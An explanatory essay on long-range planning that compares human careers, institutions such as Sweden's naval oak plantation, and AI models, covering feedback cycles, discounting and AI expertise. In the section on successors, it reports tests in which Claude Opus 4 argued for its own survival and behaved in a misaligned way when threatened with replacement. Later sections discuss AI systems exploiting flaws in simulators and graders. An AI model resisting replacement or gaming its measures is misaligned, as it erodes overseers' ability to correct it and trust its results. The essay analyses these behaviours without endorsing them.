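| How clear the result is | It rained or it didn't | Success may be due to one lucky compound or a rival's failure |
| What happens to the alternative | The weather is the same whatever the forecast was | Nobody sees how the rejected programme would have done |

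### Four results in a career

A feedback cycle is the time from a decision to a clear result the decision-maker can learn from. The number of successive cycles in a career is the career's length divided by the cycle's length.

| Time from decision to result | Successive cycles in a forty-year career |
|---|---|
| One working day | About 10,000 |
| One month | 480 |
| One year | 40 |
| Ten years | 4 |
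| Twenty-five years | 1 |

Someone who makes ten-year plans one after another sees at most four results in a forty-year career. The fourth arrives on the day of retirement, so only three can influence a later decision. For comparison, Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate by Chase and Simon that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years to learn them. Even the lower figure means learning almost fourteen new patterns a day.

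Four results are also too few to show who is good at the job. Suppose a skilled strategist chooses a successful programme 60% of the time and an ordinary one 40% of the time, a very large difference in this business. Over four independent decisions, the skilled strategist has a 48% chance of succeeding at least three times, and the ordinary one 18%. A company that required at least three successes for promotion would turn away more than half of its skilled strategists and still promote some of the ordinary ones. If each strategist made a hundred such decisions, about 98% of the skilled ones would succeed at least half the time, compared with fewer than 3% of the ordinary ones. Strategists who want to learn from their own record have the same problem, since they can't easily tell a good method from luck.

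A director could start a new programme every year instead of waiting for the last one to finish. She would have 31 results by the end of her fortieth year of work, and would learn much more from these than from four. But she would have made ten choices before seeing the first result, and if her method was wrong, she would have repeated the mistake ten times. The results would not be independent either. A change in how governments pay for drugs would affect about ten of her programmes at once, and she might mistake its effects for ten separate lessons.

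She would also learn from early results. Laboratory tests can show within months that a compound is toxic, and early trials show whether patients can tolerate it. These results make her better at running a programme, but she learns much less from them about whether she picked the right disease, because that depends on what doctors, patients and rivals are doing when the drug reaches the market.

Other people's experience can help too. The fire commanders had drawn on what Kahneman and Klein call virtual experience as well as on fires they had fought themselves, and a director can likewise read the histories of fifty earlier programmes. This is probably the best way for a person to get around the limit, and an AI with complete records could take it further. But companies write more about their successes than about programmes they quietly dropped, and a history rarely records what the board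 knew at the time and chose to ignore. The older cases also come from what was effectively a different industry. A director who started work forty years ago learned her first lesson before most of today's methods for finding drugs existed, so even her own four results may not all have taught her about the same job.

Expertise in long-range strategy is therefore scarce even among people with long experience of it. A sixty-year-old director may be excellent at judging scientists, negotiating with regulators and spotting a trial that is going wrong, because she has done each of these hundreds of times. But she has chosen a direction for the next decade perhaps only three or four times, and her colleagues may trust her judgement on that because they have seen her good judgement on other matters.

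A longer career would give a drug programme director more results to learn from, but it would not make those results more informative. Kahneman got feedback from the officer school, but his tests and interviews still revealed almost nothing about how a candidate would do. If a drug programme's success depends mainly on discoveries that nobody has made yet, a director could see the results of forty programmes and still have little to go on when choosing the next.

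## Does a longer life lead to longer plans?

Even if a longer career taught the drug company's directors little, it might make them care more about distant results, because they would be more likely to be there to see them. Economists express this reasoning as a formula. Suppose a person has a yearly risk of death m and, quite apart from that risk, cares less about later outcomes at a yearly discount rate r. Compared with the same payoff today, a payoff t years away has the weight

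exp(−(r + m)t)

The formula multiplies exp(−mt), the chance of still being alive after t years at a constant risk of death m, by exp(−rt), the effect of impatience. With r at 3% and m at 1% a year, a payoff in 50 years has a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135, so a promise of $1,000 is worth $135 today. If this person could not die, the weight would rise only to exp(−1.5), or 0.223. Halving r and leaving the person mortal would raise it more, to 0.287.

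| Yearly discount rate | Weight of a payoff in 50 years, with a 1% yearly risk of death | Weight with no risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.607 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.368 | 0.607 |
| 3% | 0.135 | 0.223 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.007 |

Removing death multiplies every weight in the table by about 1.65, which makes little difference to someone who already hardly cared about the distant future. Impatience can therefore matter more than lifespan, but this depends on whether the discount rate is larger than the yearly risk of death. A director who has a 10% yearly risk of losing her seat, and ignores whatever happens after she leaves, gives a ten-year programme a weight of 0.27 at the same 3% discount rate. Guaranteeing her seat would raise the weight to 0.74, while cutting her discount rate to zero instead would raise it only to 0.37.

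The formula also assumes that a payoff is worthless to someone who has died. But grandparents who save for a child's education value it even if they won't live to see it, and m drops out of the formula for such outcomes. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a short life shortens people's plans.

### Do people who expect to live longer invest more?

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder of the nervous system that usually appears in middle age and shortens life. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had started with the same risk and found that those with the mutation completed less education and less job training than those without it. The estimated elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy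 was about 1.0, meaning that a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with roughly 10% less college attendance.

In an earlier version of the study, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012) looked at college completion instead and estimated 0.40. They used that figure to calculate that life expectancy explains about 10% of the differences in college enrolment between countries. However, Huntington's disease can affect a person's thinking if it starts early, which would make college less rewarding for reasons unrelated to how long the person expects to live.

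A study of Sri Lanka avoids this problem. Between 1946 and 1953, the risk of dying in childbirth there fell by 70%. Schoolgirls could then expect to live longer, although their current health had not improved. In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney tested whether girls' education rose more, relative to boys', in areas where maternal deaths had fallen further. They found that each extra year of life expectancy added 0.11 years of education, or about a month of school, and raised literacy by 0.7 percentage points. In their 2009 working paper, they estimated that the whole decline in maternal deaths increased women's life expectancy at age 15 by 4.1% and their years of education by 4.0%. Education therefore rose almost in proportion to life expectancy, much as in the published estimate for Huntington's disease, although the two studies measured different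 things.

Studies that compare whole countries have less consistent results. In slides about the Sri Lankan study, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney list two papers that found a large effect of life expectancy on education and one, by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, that found none. The Huntington's and Sri Lankan studies deserve more weight because each compared otherwise similar people who had different life expectancies.

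People seem to respond to how long they expect to live, but these results come from ordinary human lifespans. Extra years should matter less as a life gets longer, because the income they add comes later and later. At a 3% discount rate, a qualification that adds $1,000 a year is worth about $23,300 over a forty-year career and $33,300, only 43% more, over a career that never ends.

### Executives on their way out

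The directors' problem is closer to that of a chief executive about to retire. Research spending lowers this year's profit, and a successor will get the credit if the research works. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that companies spent less on research in the period before their chief executives left.

Other economists soon disputed this. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman suggested in 1993 that poor results were the real cause, since a company in trouble is likely both to cut research and to lose its chief executive. Gibbons and Murphy, in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected executives to cut investment in their last years, because most would leave before many investments paid off and their bonuses depended on current earnings. Instead, they found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in those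 years.

*R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* accepts that the cuts happen but questions the usual explanation for them. Companies publish what they spend on research, so a board can see a cut and respond to it. The paper cites evidence from Cheng (2004) that pay committees respond by changing the contracts of executives close to retirement so that cutting research doesn't benefit them.

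A contract can also shorten an executive's planning horizon without bringing retirement any closer. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* describes how 723 companies responded to an accounting rule adopted in 2004 by letting their chief executives use stock options immediately instead of years later. This removed 78% of the incentive that the executives had from shares and options they could not yet cash in.

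Shareholders also press executives to think short-term. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* cites a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in which 78% of American chief executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to beat the market's expectations. An executive of forty has the same reason to do this as one of sixty-four, which counts against the assumption that the human lifespan is what keeps company plans short.

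### How organisations outlive their planners

An organisation can pursue a plan for longer than any of its members will live, because it replaces them a few at a time. Swedish forest research is an example, because trees grow too slowly for one person to follow an experiment from start to finish.

Karlsson, Näsén Ahlbäck and colleagues (2025), in *SLU:s gamla paradförsök av ek, lärk, ask, lind, tall och sitkagran*, describe an experiment that Sweden's new forest research institute set up in July 1902 in a stand of 152-year-old pines. Researchers kept measuring the trees as the institute twice changed its name, merged into a forestry college and became part of a university. They took the sixteenth set of measurements in 2023.

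The same university's records also show how such plans go wrong. Before 1925, researchers usually set up a single plot for each way of managing the trees, because Ronald Fisher had not yet published his textbook on statistical methods. With only one plot each, researchers can't easily separate the effect of thinning a forest from that of slightly better soil. The oldest oak plots will hold only 10 to 13 trees when the stand is mature, which Karlsson and colleagues consider barely enough for a good average. The university closed one ash experiment in 2023, after 21 rounds of measurement, because of a tree disease.

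People also forget what a plan was for. On the island of Visingsö, a forester set up three of the oldest oak plots in 1898. Karlsson and colleagues could not establish who had proposed them or who was responsible for them over the next twenty years. Researchers kept measuring oaks for more than a century, but according to Skog Alnarp's *Historiska resultat* (2022), a university newsletter, the results lay unused until Per-Magnus Ekö and Ulf Johansson digitised and analysed them. The Swedish state had originally planted the oaks for a different purpose.

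### The oaks of Visingsö

In the early nineteenth century, Sweden was running out of oak for its warships. *The oak forest on Visingsö* explains that the country had lost the oak forests of Swedish Pomerania, on the southern shore of the Baltic, after the Napoleonic Wars. Much of the best timber at home was gone too. According to Johansson's *Ekhistoria från Blekinge & Visingsö*, a committee recommended in 1819 that the Crown look after its oak woods and plant new ones, and a naval officer then spent several years listing the country's oaks county by county.

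In 1829 Sweden's parliament approved a plan to plant about 61 hectares of oak every year for 200 years, for a total of more than 12,000 hectares. The planting would have ended around 2030. At a 3% discount rate, $1,000 of timber ready in 150 years is worth about $11 today, so an ordinary investor would probably not have planted the oaks. Parliament wanted to ensure that Sweden would have a navy, and it apparently cared almost as much about the navy of the distant future as about the one it had.

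Parliament had intended to start on the mainland, but a royal forester named af Ström had noticed some very fine oaks on Visingsö, in Lake Vättern, and persuaded the king to start there. The boat carrying the first saplings ran aground in November 1831, but mild weather allowed the workers to plant them in December. They planted 23,479 oaks that winter, with ash, elm and maple in between to make the oaks grow tall and straight. Larches were added later, but they grew so fast that the foresters had to cut them down in the 1860s and 1870s.

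By 1841 the planters had covered about 235 hectares, well under half of what the plan required for its first ten years. Around 1850 they had nearly finished planting on Visingsö, and the king started looking for more land. Parliament refused to let him plant oaks on another royal estate, because it was too far north and the land was expensive. Around the same time, critics began to point out that navies might no longer build wooden warships by the time the oaks were ready. In 1862 the *Monitor*, an armoured steamship designed by the Swedish engineer John Ericsson, proved a great success in the American Civil War. Johansson thinks this probably convinced most people that a new era was coming, and the state gave up its plans for further planting.

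The trees already in the ground kept growing. The planting board handed them over to a national forestry agency, and since 1996 they have been part of the National Property Board's forests. According to Atlas Obscura, the navy showed no interest when they were ready, almost 150 years after the first planting. Jönköping Municipality's *Visingsö ekskog* lists the original planting as more than 300,000 oaks and the present forest as about 360 hectares, roughly 3% of what parliament had planned. Buyers have used the timber for floors, interiors and whisky barrels.

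The state was patient enough to look after the oaks for a century and a half, long after the navy had stopped needing them. Its mistake was to assume in 1829 that a navy in the 1980s would want oak. That was reasonable at the time, because navies had built ships from oak for centuries. Other countries made the same mistake, and the International Oak Society describes similar naval plantings in Denmark, France, Britain and the United States. Denmark had a particularly good reason to plant, because the British had just seized its entire fleet.

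The discounting formula can include this risk as a third rate, h, the yearly chance that the purpose of a plan disappears. If h is only 1%, there is a 22% chance that someone will still want the result after 150 years. A government can bring the risk of its own death close to zero and become as patient as it likes, but neither reduces h, and an AI that never died would have the same problem.

Sweden still benefited from its oaks, because oak has many uses. A similar French forest supplied beams for the new spire of Notre-Dame, and the researchers who measured the trees on Visingsö learned how to manage oak woods. None of this was planned, but it suggests that someone planning far beyond what anyone can predict should prefer things that would still be useful if their original purpose disappeared. The drug company's directors might do better to build a laboratory that can work on many diseases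 than one limited to a single disease.

### Does an AI have a lifespan?

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. The file does not age, and anyone who has it can copy it, so in that sense a model could last indefinitely.

The products that people use have very short lives. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex for 14 October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. That would give it less than six months in OpenAI's main products. OpenAI (2026) had already announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex at the end of August, and GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

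OpenAI left all three retired models available to programmers through its paid interface. OpenAI (2026) also explains that it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, brought it back after some paying users asked for more time, and then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. How long a model stays in use depends on what customers want and what it costs to run, much as a director's career depends on the shareholders.

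If an AI system cared only about what happened while it was in service, and systems of its kind lasted six months on average, its yearly risk rate would be 2, or 200%. Even with no impatience, it would give a payoff one year away a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135, the same weight that the mortal person at the start of this section gives a payoff 50 years away. By this measure, today's AI systems have much shorter lives than the directors.

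Some developers have started to keep their old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised this as more than he had seen from any other AI developer, but said much remained to be done, especially in preserving access to old models.

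But a preserved model can't notice that a trial has failed, or change a plan in response, unless someone runs it. Anthropic says it cannot keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, but the company has not promised to do the same for other models. Anthropic's commitment to preserve models also lasts only as long as the company does, so in practice an AI's lifespan depends on institutions, like the ones that looked after the oaks.

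### Would a successor keep the goal?

The loss of one model might not matter if its successor had the same goals. People often rely on successors in this way when they train an apprentice or leave a business to their children. Long-term planning would then depend on how often a goal is lost, which could happen much less often than a model is replaced.

For example, suppose a new model takes over every six months on average, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's goal. The goal has a yearly risk rate of 0.2 rather than 2, so a payoff ten years away has a weight of 0.135. If each successor had a 99% chance of keeping the goal, the weight would be 0.82. A series of short-lived systems could therefore pursue a very long plan, but only if each one passed on the goal very reliably.

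Anthropic's tests contain a hint that some models treat successors differently depending on the successors' values. In fictional scenarios, the company told Claude Opus 4 that it would soon be taken offline and replaced by another model. Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left it no other option.

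These scenarios were invented, and they tested how a model responds to an immediate threat of replacement, not whether it would prepare for one over several years. Models also differ in how they respond to being retired. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed it. Claude Opus 3 said it was at peace with retiring but hoped that its "spark" would "endure in some form to light the way for future models". Anthropic warns that an interview's context can bias such answers.

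A goal may not carry over from one model to the next. The developer trains each new model and decides what to change, and one reason to build a new model is to correct faults in the old one. A goal might survive because the developer wants it to, or because the new model learns from text that the old one wrote. But a developer that regards the goal as a fault will try to remove it.

The most dependable way to continue a plan is probably to store it outside the model. A drug company using an AI to run a ten-year programme could record the plan, the reasons for it and the results so far, and give them to whichever model it was using that year, as it already does for a new director when the old one retires. This would work even if no model lasted more than a few months, but the long-term goal would then be the company's rather than the model's.

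### Do language models prefer to wait?

Psychologists measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 such choices and found both models less patient than people. GPT-3.5 seemed to prefer the earlier reward regardless of the amounts, while GPT-4 weighed amounts against delays but discounted later rewards much more steeply than people usually do.

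Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked GPT-4o to choose between sums of money available at different times. Its choices fit a hyperbolic curve well, in which a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). This weight drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Many people's choices also follow this pattern, which leads them to change their minds as the rewards get closer.

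Suppose k is 0.2. Then $110 tomorrow is worth about $92 today, so the planner takes $100 now instead. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the planner prefers the $110, because today the $100 is worth about $14.30 and the $110 about $15.30. But after 30 days, the choice is again between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the planner takes the $100. Someone like this can make excellent long-term plans and abandon each one just as it starts to require patience, and living longer wouldn't change that.

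These answers are hard to interpret because a model never has to wait for the money and has nothing to spend it on. Language models also learn from text written by people, so they may be repeating what people tend to say about money. Goli and Singh found that the models were more patient in German and Mandarin than in languages that mark the future more strongly, which would be odd if each model had one fixed discount rate. All three models are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may answer differently.

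A model's answers to a questionnaire may have little to do with how it behaves at work. A model that prefers $100 today to a larger sum later might still draw up a sensible thirty-year pension plan when asked. It would use the client's discount rate, or whatever rate the instructions imply. The discount factor that developers use in training is separate from both that rate and the preference the model states in a questionnaire.

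### A long life without long-term goals

An AI's lifespan limits how long it can pursue a goal but does not determine the goal. A chess program that ran for a thousand years would play many separate games, with no reason to lose today's game to improve its chances next century. The Swedish politicians of 1829, by contrast, had a goal that extended more than a century beyond their deaths.

A long-term goal is more likely to make a system seek a long life than a long life is to give it long-term goals. Bostrom argues that a system with almost any final goal that lies in the future has a reason to keep itself running, because it can do more for the goal if it still exists. But this argument assumes the system already has such a goal, and a system without one will not acquire it just because its files last forever.

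Developers might deliberately give an AI a long-term goal. A company that wants an AI to manage a forest or a pension fund has good reason to reward it for distant results, and an AI that could stay in service for decades would be better suited to the work. But the company would still have to choose the goal and find a way to train the AI to pursue it.

Unlimited life and unlimited patience could also make some plans worse. An owner deciding when to cut down an oak wood should wait as long as the timber gains value faster than r + m, ignoring what else she could grow on the land. With r at 3% and m at 1%, she cuts the trees once their value grows by less than 4% a year. If both rates are zero, she waits until the trees stop gaining value. With an investment that never stopped growing, she would never have a reason to collect. A director who could not die and did not mind waiting would have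 a similar problem, because she could always run one more trial before deciding which disease to work on.

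## Can an AI accumulate expertise without the limits of a human career?

A long life makes a planner wiser only if the planner learns from it. An AI seems to have several ways to learn that the drug company's directors lack. It can read more than any person and practise in simulation, and developers can make copies of it that can pool what they learn. These advantages are large in fields where results come quickly, and much smaller where it takes ten years to find out whether a decision was right.

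### Reading more than any person

Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads or hears about ten pages a day. Ten pages come to about 5,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models process), which makes roughly 2 million a year. Barak and Edelman state that a worker would need 5 million years to take in a training set of a trillion tokens, but at 2 million a year the correct figure is 500,000 years. Five million years would be right for ten trillion tokens, and developers have since trained models on more than that.

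Half a million years is still 12,500 forty-year careers, so the error doesn't weaken their point. They use the comparison to argue that a model acquires many of its basic abilities in training and that a few years on the job would add little. But a chemist takes in only about 80 million tokens of language over her career and can become excellent at her job, so she learns far more from each token than a model that needs a trillion. This comparison is rough, because she also learns from what she sees and does in the laboratory, and the model's trillion tokens cover many subjects besides chemistry.

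Reading helps less when nobody has written down what the reader needs to know, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this is the case for most kinds of work. Many texts describe or give advice on running a company or negotiating a deal, but they don't record the steps anyone took. Programming is the major exception, because the code that programmers publish is the work itself. Reed compares training a model on business books to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which writes persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

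An AI director could read every published drug trial in an afternoon and become highly knowledgeable about chemistry and the mistakes other companies have admitted. It would find much less about how boards chose which diseases to pursue, and almost nothing about the ones they rejected.

### Learning faster from fewer examples

A planner who needed fewer examples could learn more from such sparse records. Sotala argues that AI could come to learn from fewer examples than people need, as well as in less time. People already differ greatly in how much practice they need. Some child prodigies perform like adult professionals before adolescence despite having practised far less, and psychologists have found that prodigies tend to have exceptional working memories and pay unusual attention to detail. Children who already play one instrument learn a second one faster, partly because reading music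 no longer takes up their working memory. Sotala infers that an AI with a larger working memory could master more complicated skills in one go.

An AI could also study harder than people can. Chess students improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move, looking it up, and, if they guessed wrong, working out what they missed. People can keep this up only for short periods. An AI with enough computing power could study everything it observed this way.

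Sotala concedes that the returns to intelligence probably diminish sharply at some point. But some limits on human brains have nothing to do with those returns, such as the width of the birth canal, the energy neurons use and the speed of their signals. It would therefore be quite a coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at just the level humans have reached.

His evidence that extra ability continues to help comes from a fifty-year American study of exceptionally talented young people. Researchers compared the top and bottom quarters of a group drawn from the most able 1% of the population. In the top quarter, 32% earned a doctorate and 7.5% a patent, compared with 20% and 3.8% in the bottom quarter. Among people with one-in-10,000 ability, 19% had a patent. These differences are large, but they don't show that cleverer people choose better ten-year strategies, because doctorates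 and patents reward work that examiners can judge when it is finished.

Reed objects more bluntly that learning a hundred times more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. He thinks this is true of most economically important tasks. He also doubts that developers have improved efficiency as much as they claim, since better data seems to explain much of the progress. Reed warns at the start of his essay that he often makes its claims flippantly, and "no examples" is too strong for the drug company, which has some records of earlier programmes. But if it has thirty of them, all from the same company and the same decades, a very efficient learner will quite soon learn all they contain.

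### Can an AI learn from recordings?

Sotala reports the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's objection that even a brilliant AI would have to learn slowly, because knowledge requires interaction with the world and interaction takes time.

Sotala replies that a learner can get feedback without acting. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from records of human games and by playing against itself, with little need for human opponents. Sotala admits that Go is a special case because its rules let a program simulate it perfectly. To check its predictions about social behaviour, an AI would need outside data, but people have put an enormous amount of that data online. An AI could read the first half of an argument on a forum, predict the second half and compare its prediction with what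 people wrote. He notes that fairly crude software could already judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends could.

He also concedes that physics would probably require new experiments. But he says an AI could begin with subjects that need little contact with the world, such as mathematics and software security, and might become very capable from those alone.

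This seems right about learning to predict people, but less convincing about learning to plan. A planner has to choose between possible actions, and a recording shows only what happened after the one somebody took. Predicting the second half of a forum argument is also different from joining it, because the other participants would respond to what the AI wrote.

Reed supports this point with an argument he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of buyers reveal what a product is worth by how they behave once it is on sale. Before that, no company can buy the information, because the buyers have not made up their minds. If he is right, some of what a drug company needs to know about year ten will not exist until then.

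### Practising in simulation

A pilot can crash a simulated aircraft a hundred times before she flies a real one. The drug company could similarly build a computer model of its industry and let an AI run it through ten simulated years in a minute. At that rate, the AI would go through about 525,000 simulated decades in a year.

Whether the AI learned anything useful would depend on the model. If the programmers assumed that rivals never switch from one disease to another, the AI would learn over half a million decades that it can safely announce its plans early. It would become extremely good at a strategy that fails as soon as a real rival reads the announcement. More practice makes this worse, because it gives the AI more chances to find whatever the programmers got wrong. Reed's title refers to this problem through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when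 people make it their target.

Even measures of finished work can mislead. Reed cites SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix bugs in real programs. He says the people who maintain those programs would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. If graders can be wrong that often about fixes that anyone can inspect today, they seem unlikely to score a simulated decade reliably.

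A long horizon also makes training harder, even in a good simulator. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Barak and Edelman point out that when the reward comes only at the end, the useful signal can shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps is (1 − p)^H. With p at 5%, about 60% of attempts get through ten steps, but only 0.6% get through a hundred. A thousand attempts at the hundred-step task would therefore produce about six successes to learn from.

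In a game, a program can get around this by returning to a promising position and trying something different, but the directors can't go back to March of year two and make another decision. Barak and Edelman think this ability to go back helps explain why AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, did so well.

### Copies that pool what they learn

When an experienced chemist retires, her replacement has to learn the field from the beginning. A developer who has trained one good AI chemist can make a thousand copies within hours, avoiding much of the training each new expert would otherwise need. People can't copy their expertise this way, which is part of why they face what Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

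Copies can also share the experience they gain at work. The developer can train the next version on records of what each copy did, or the copies can keep shared notes. A thousand copies that each handle ten customer complaints a day would together handle 10,000 cases daily, as many as a person would see in a career at one per working day. Each case has a clear result within days, and most are largely unrelated to each other.

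The results of long-range plans are more alike, because they share the same decade. A recession or a new law affects them all. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between any two results, ρ. If n programmes each have the same correlation with one another, their average tells a planner about as much as this number of independent programmes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A thousand programmes with a correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 10. Beyond the first few dozen, extra copies add little because they mostly learn about the same recession.

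The company can get around part of this by having 500 copies follow one strategy while 500 follow another. Anything that affected both groups equally would cancel out, and if one strategy really succeeded 60% of the time and the other 40%, the difference would be obvious. The company would then know which strategy was better in that decade, though not whether it would be better in the next one.

A more ordinary problem is that each copy of the AI needs its own programme to make decisions about, with laboratories, patients and years of funding, and no company can pay for a thousand of those. The copies could work for different companies, but then rivals would have to agree to share their records. Reed expects access to such data to become a source of power.

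### A thousand copies still wait ten years

Suppose money is unlimited and a thousand copies of an AI each begin a ten-year programme on the same day. Ten years later they have a thousand results. They can then start a second round that uses what they learned, and it will finish in year twenty.

| Over forty years | One director | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| Results after ten years | 1 | 1,000 |
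| Results after forty years | 4 | 4,000 |
| Rounds that can build on an earlier one | 3 | 3 |

How much the copies gain depends on the question. Suppose the company wants to find the best size for a research programme, there are about a thousand possible sizes, and each result shows only whether the programme was too large or too small. A single immortal director would start in the middle and halve the range after each result. She would need ten programmes, one after another, which would take a century. The thousand copies could try all the sizes at once and know in ten years. Saving ninety years is a large advantage, but the thousand copies are only ten times faster than the one director, and they run a thousand programmes to learn what she would learn from ten.

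The copies do much worse when each question depends on the answer to the last one. A company may have to see a treatment fail before it learns that the disease is really two diseases and can start looking for a treatment for the second. If a project requires three such lessons and each takes ten years, the project takes thirty years whether one copy works on it or a million do.

Thinking faster doesn't change this much either. If a ten-year programme involves two years of thinking and eight of waiting for patients to get better or worse, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster would still take 8.02 years. In the 40 years a human director needs to complete four programmes, the AI would complete almost five.

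### What intelligence has to wait for

The people who build these systems acknowledge some of these limits. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person. At that speed, forty years of thinking would take between five months and four years. He repeated the definition in 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Because Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in what people expect from AI, the obstacles he lists are better evidence than his hopes.

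He proposes asking, for any task, how much being smarter would help and how soon. A project can have more intelligence than it can use, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He guesses that five things limit how much intelligence helps.

| What limits intelligence | Amodei's example | In the drug company |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals respond at a fixed speed | Patients may need years of treatment before anyone knows whether it works |
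| Missing data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more results from accelerators | Nobody knows how the rejected programmes would have done |
| Complexity | Three bodies pulling on each other by gravity soon become unpredictable | Each rival's best move depends on what the others do |
| Human constraints | Laws on clinical trials, and people's unwillingness to change their habits | A regulator won't approve a drug without trials |
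| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Some promising compounds fall apart before they reach the patient |

Amodei nevertheless expects intelligence to speed up biology enormously. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new method of measuring or altering living things. He also thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or faster. A small number of people make them, often more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

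CRISPR is a good example because the delay does seem to have come from a shortage of insight. It is less clear how many such cases there are, because people notice the discoveries that came late and turned out to be possible, but nobody keeps a list of the ideas that clever people had early and that went nowhere.

Amodei also expects the limits to loosen. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or design trials that need fewer patients. This would shorten the feedback cycle, which could help the directors more than any number of copies. If AI cut a ten-year programme to five, a forty-year career would contain eight results instead of four. But the company would first have to check whether the shorter trials gave the right answers, which it could only do by comparing them with some long ones.

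### When early results can stand in for late ones

An early result is useful to the extent that it predicts the final one. For example, heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so suppressing those beats seemed likely to help. When American researchers tested this in a large trial in the late 1980s, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients taking them died at a higher rate than those taking a placebo.

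Even a weak early sign can be very useful when there are many candidates to choose from. Suppose a company runs lab tests on a thousand compounds, and the results have a correlation of 0.3 with how well the drugs eventually work. If both follow a bell curve, the compound with the best test result will on average work about one standard deviation better than a typical one. The company would gain roughly as much by putting four compounds picked at random through full trials and keeping the best. Lab screening takes months instead of years, so it makes sense even when the test is poor.

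The method works for compounds because there are thousands of them and the test is always the same. A first-year measure of whether the company picked the right disease is harder to identify. The company could count early sales enquiries or ask doctors for their opinions, but it has chosen a disease too few times to know how well either predicts success.

Old records can provide that knowledge if there are many similar cases, if somebody wrote down what the planners knew at the time, and if the world still works much as it did then. An AI could then predict how each case ended before seeing the outcome and check its prediction, as the chess student does with a grandmaster's games. This is difficult for a language model because its training data probably includes the outcome. If it is asked to judge a programme that began in 2005, it may repeat a report that the drug failed instead of making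 a prediction. Its developer could train a separate model only on text from before 2005, but that text would not cover the newer methods that chemists use today.

### Learning on the job

A human director also improves between big decisions, by learning which colleague exaggerates and which laboratory is always late. Sotala expects this sort of adaptation to matter more for AI than any master plan. He thinks an AI could not plan for every possibility, but might react to new situations faster and better than its opponents, much as a chess expert wins without working out the whole game at the first move.

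To accumulate expertise, an AI system needs continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after its initial training. Most language models do very little of this. Their weights stay the same while people use them, so a model that has worked on a project for a month retains nothing from that work except what is in its context window or its notes.

Developers could continue the training, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its old task requires them to add up to 2, and training has set both to 1. A new task requires w₁ to be 3 and doesn't involve w₂. Training on the new task raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the weights now add up to 4 and the old skill is gone. Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both tasks, but the new examples had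 no effect on w₂. Training can find this solution if the developer mixes old examples with the new ones, but the developer then has to keep the old examples and go on paying to train on them, and their number grows every year.

Networks can also become worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained standard networks on long series of tasks and found that they gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than much simpler systems. Many of their internal units had stopped responding to any input. Continually resetting a small number of the least useful units to random values kept the networks learning. These networks were far smaller than today's language models, so the result only suggests that long training may cause the same problem in larger ones, and that it may be fixable.

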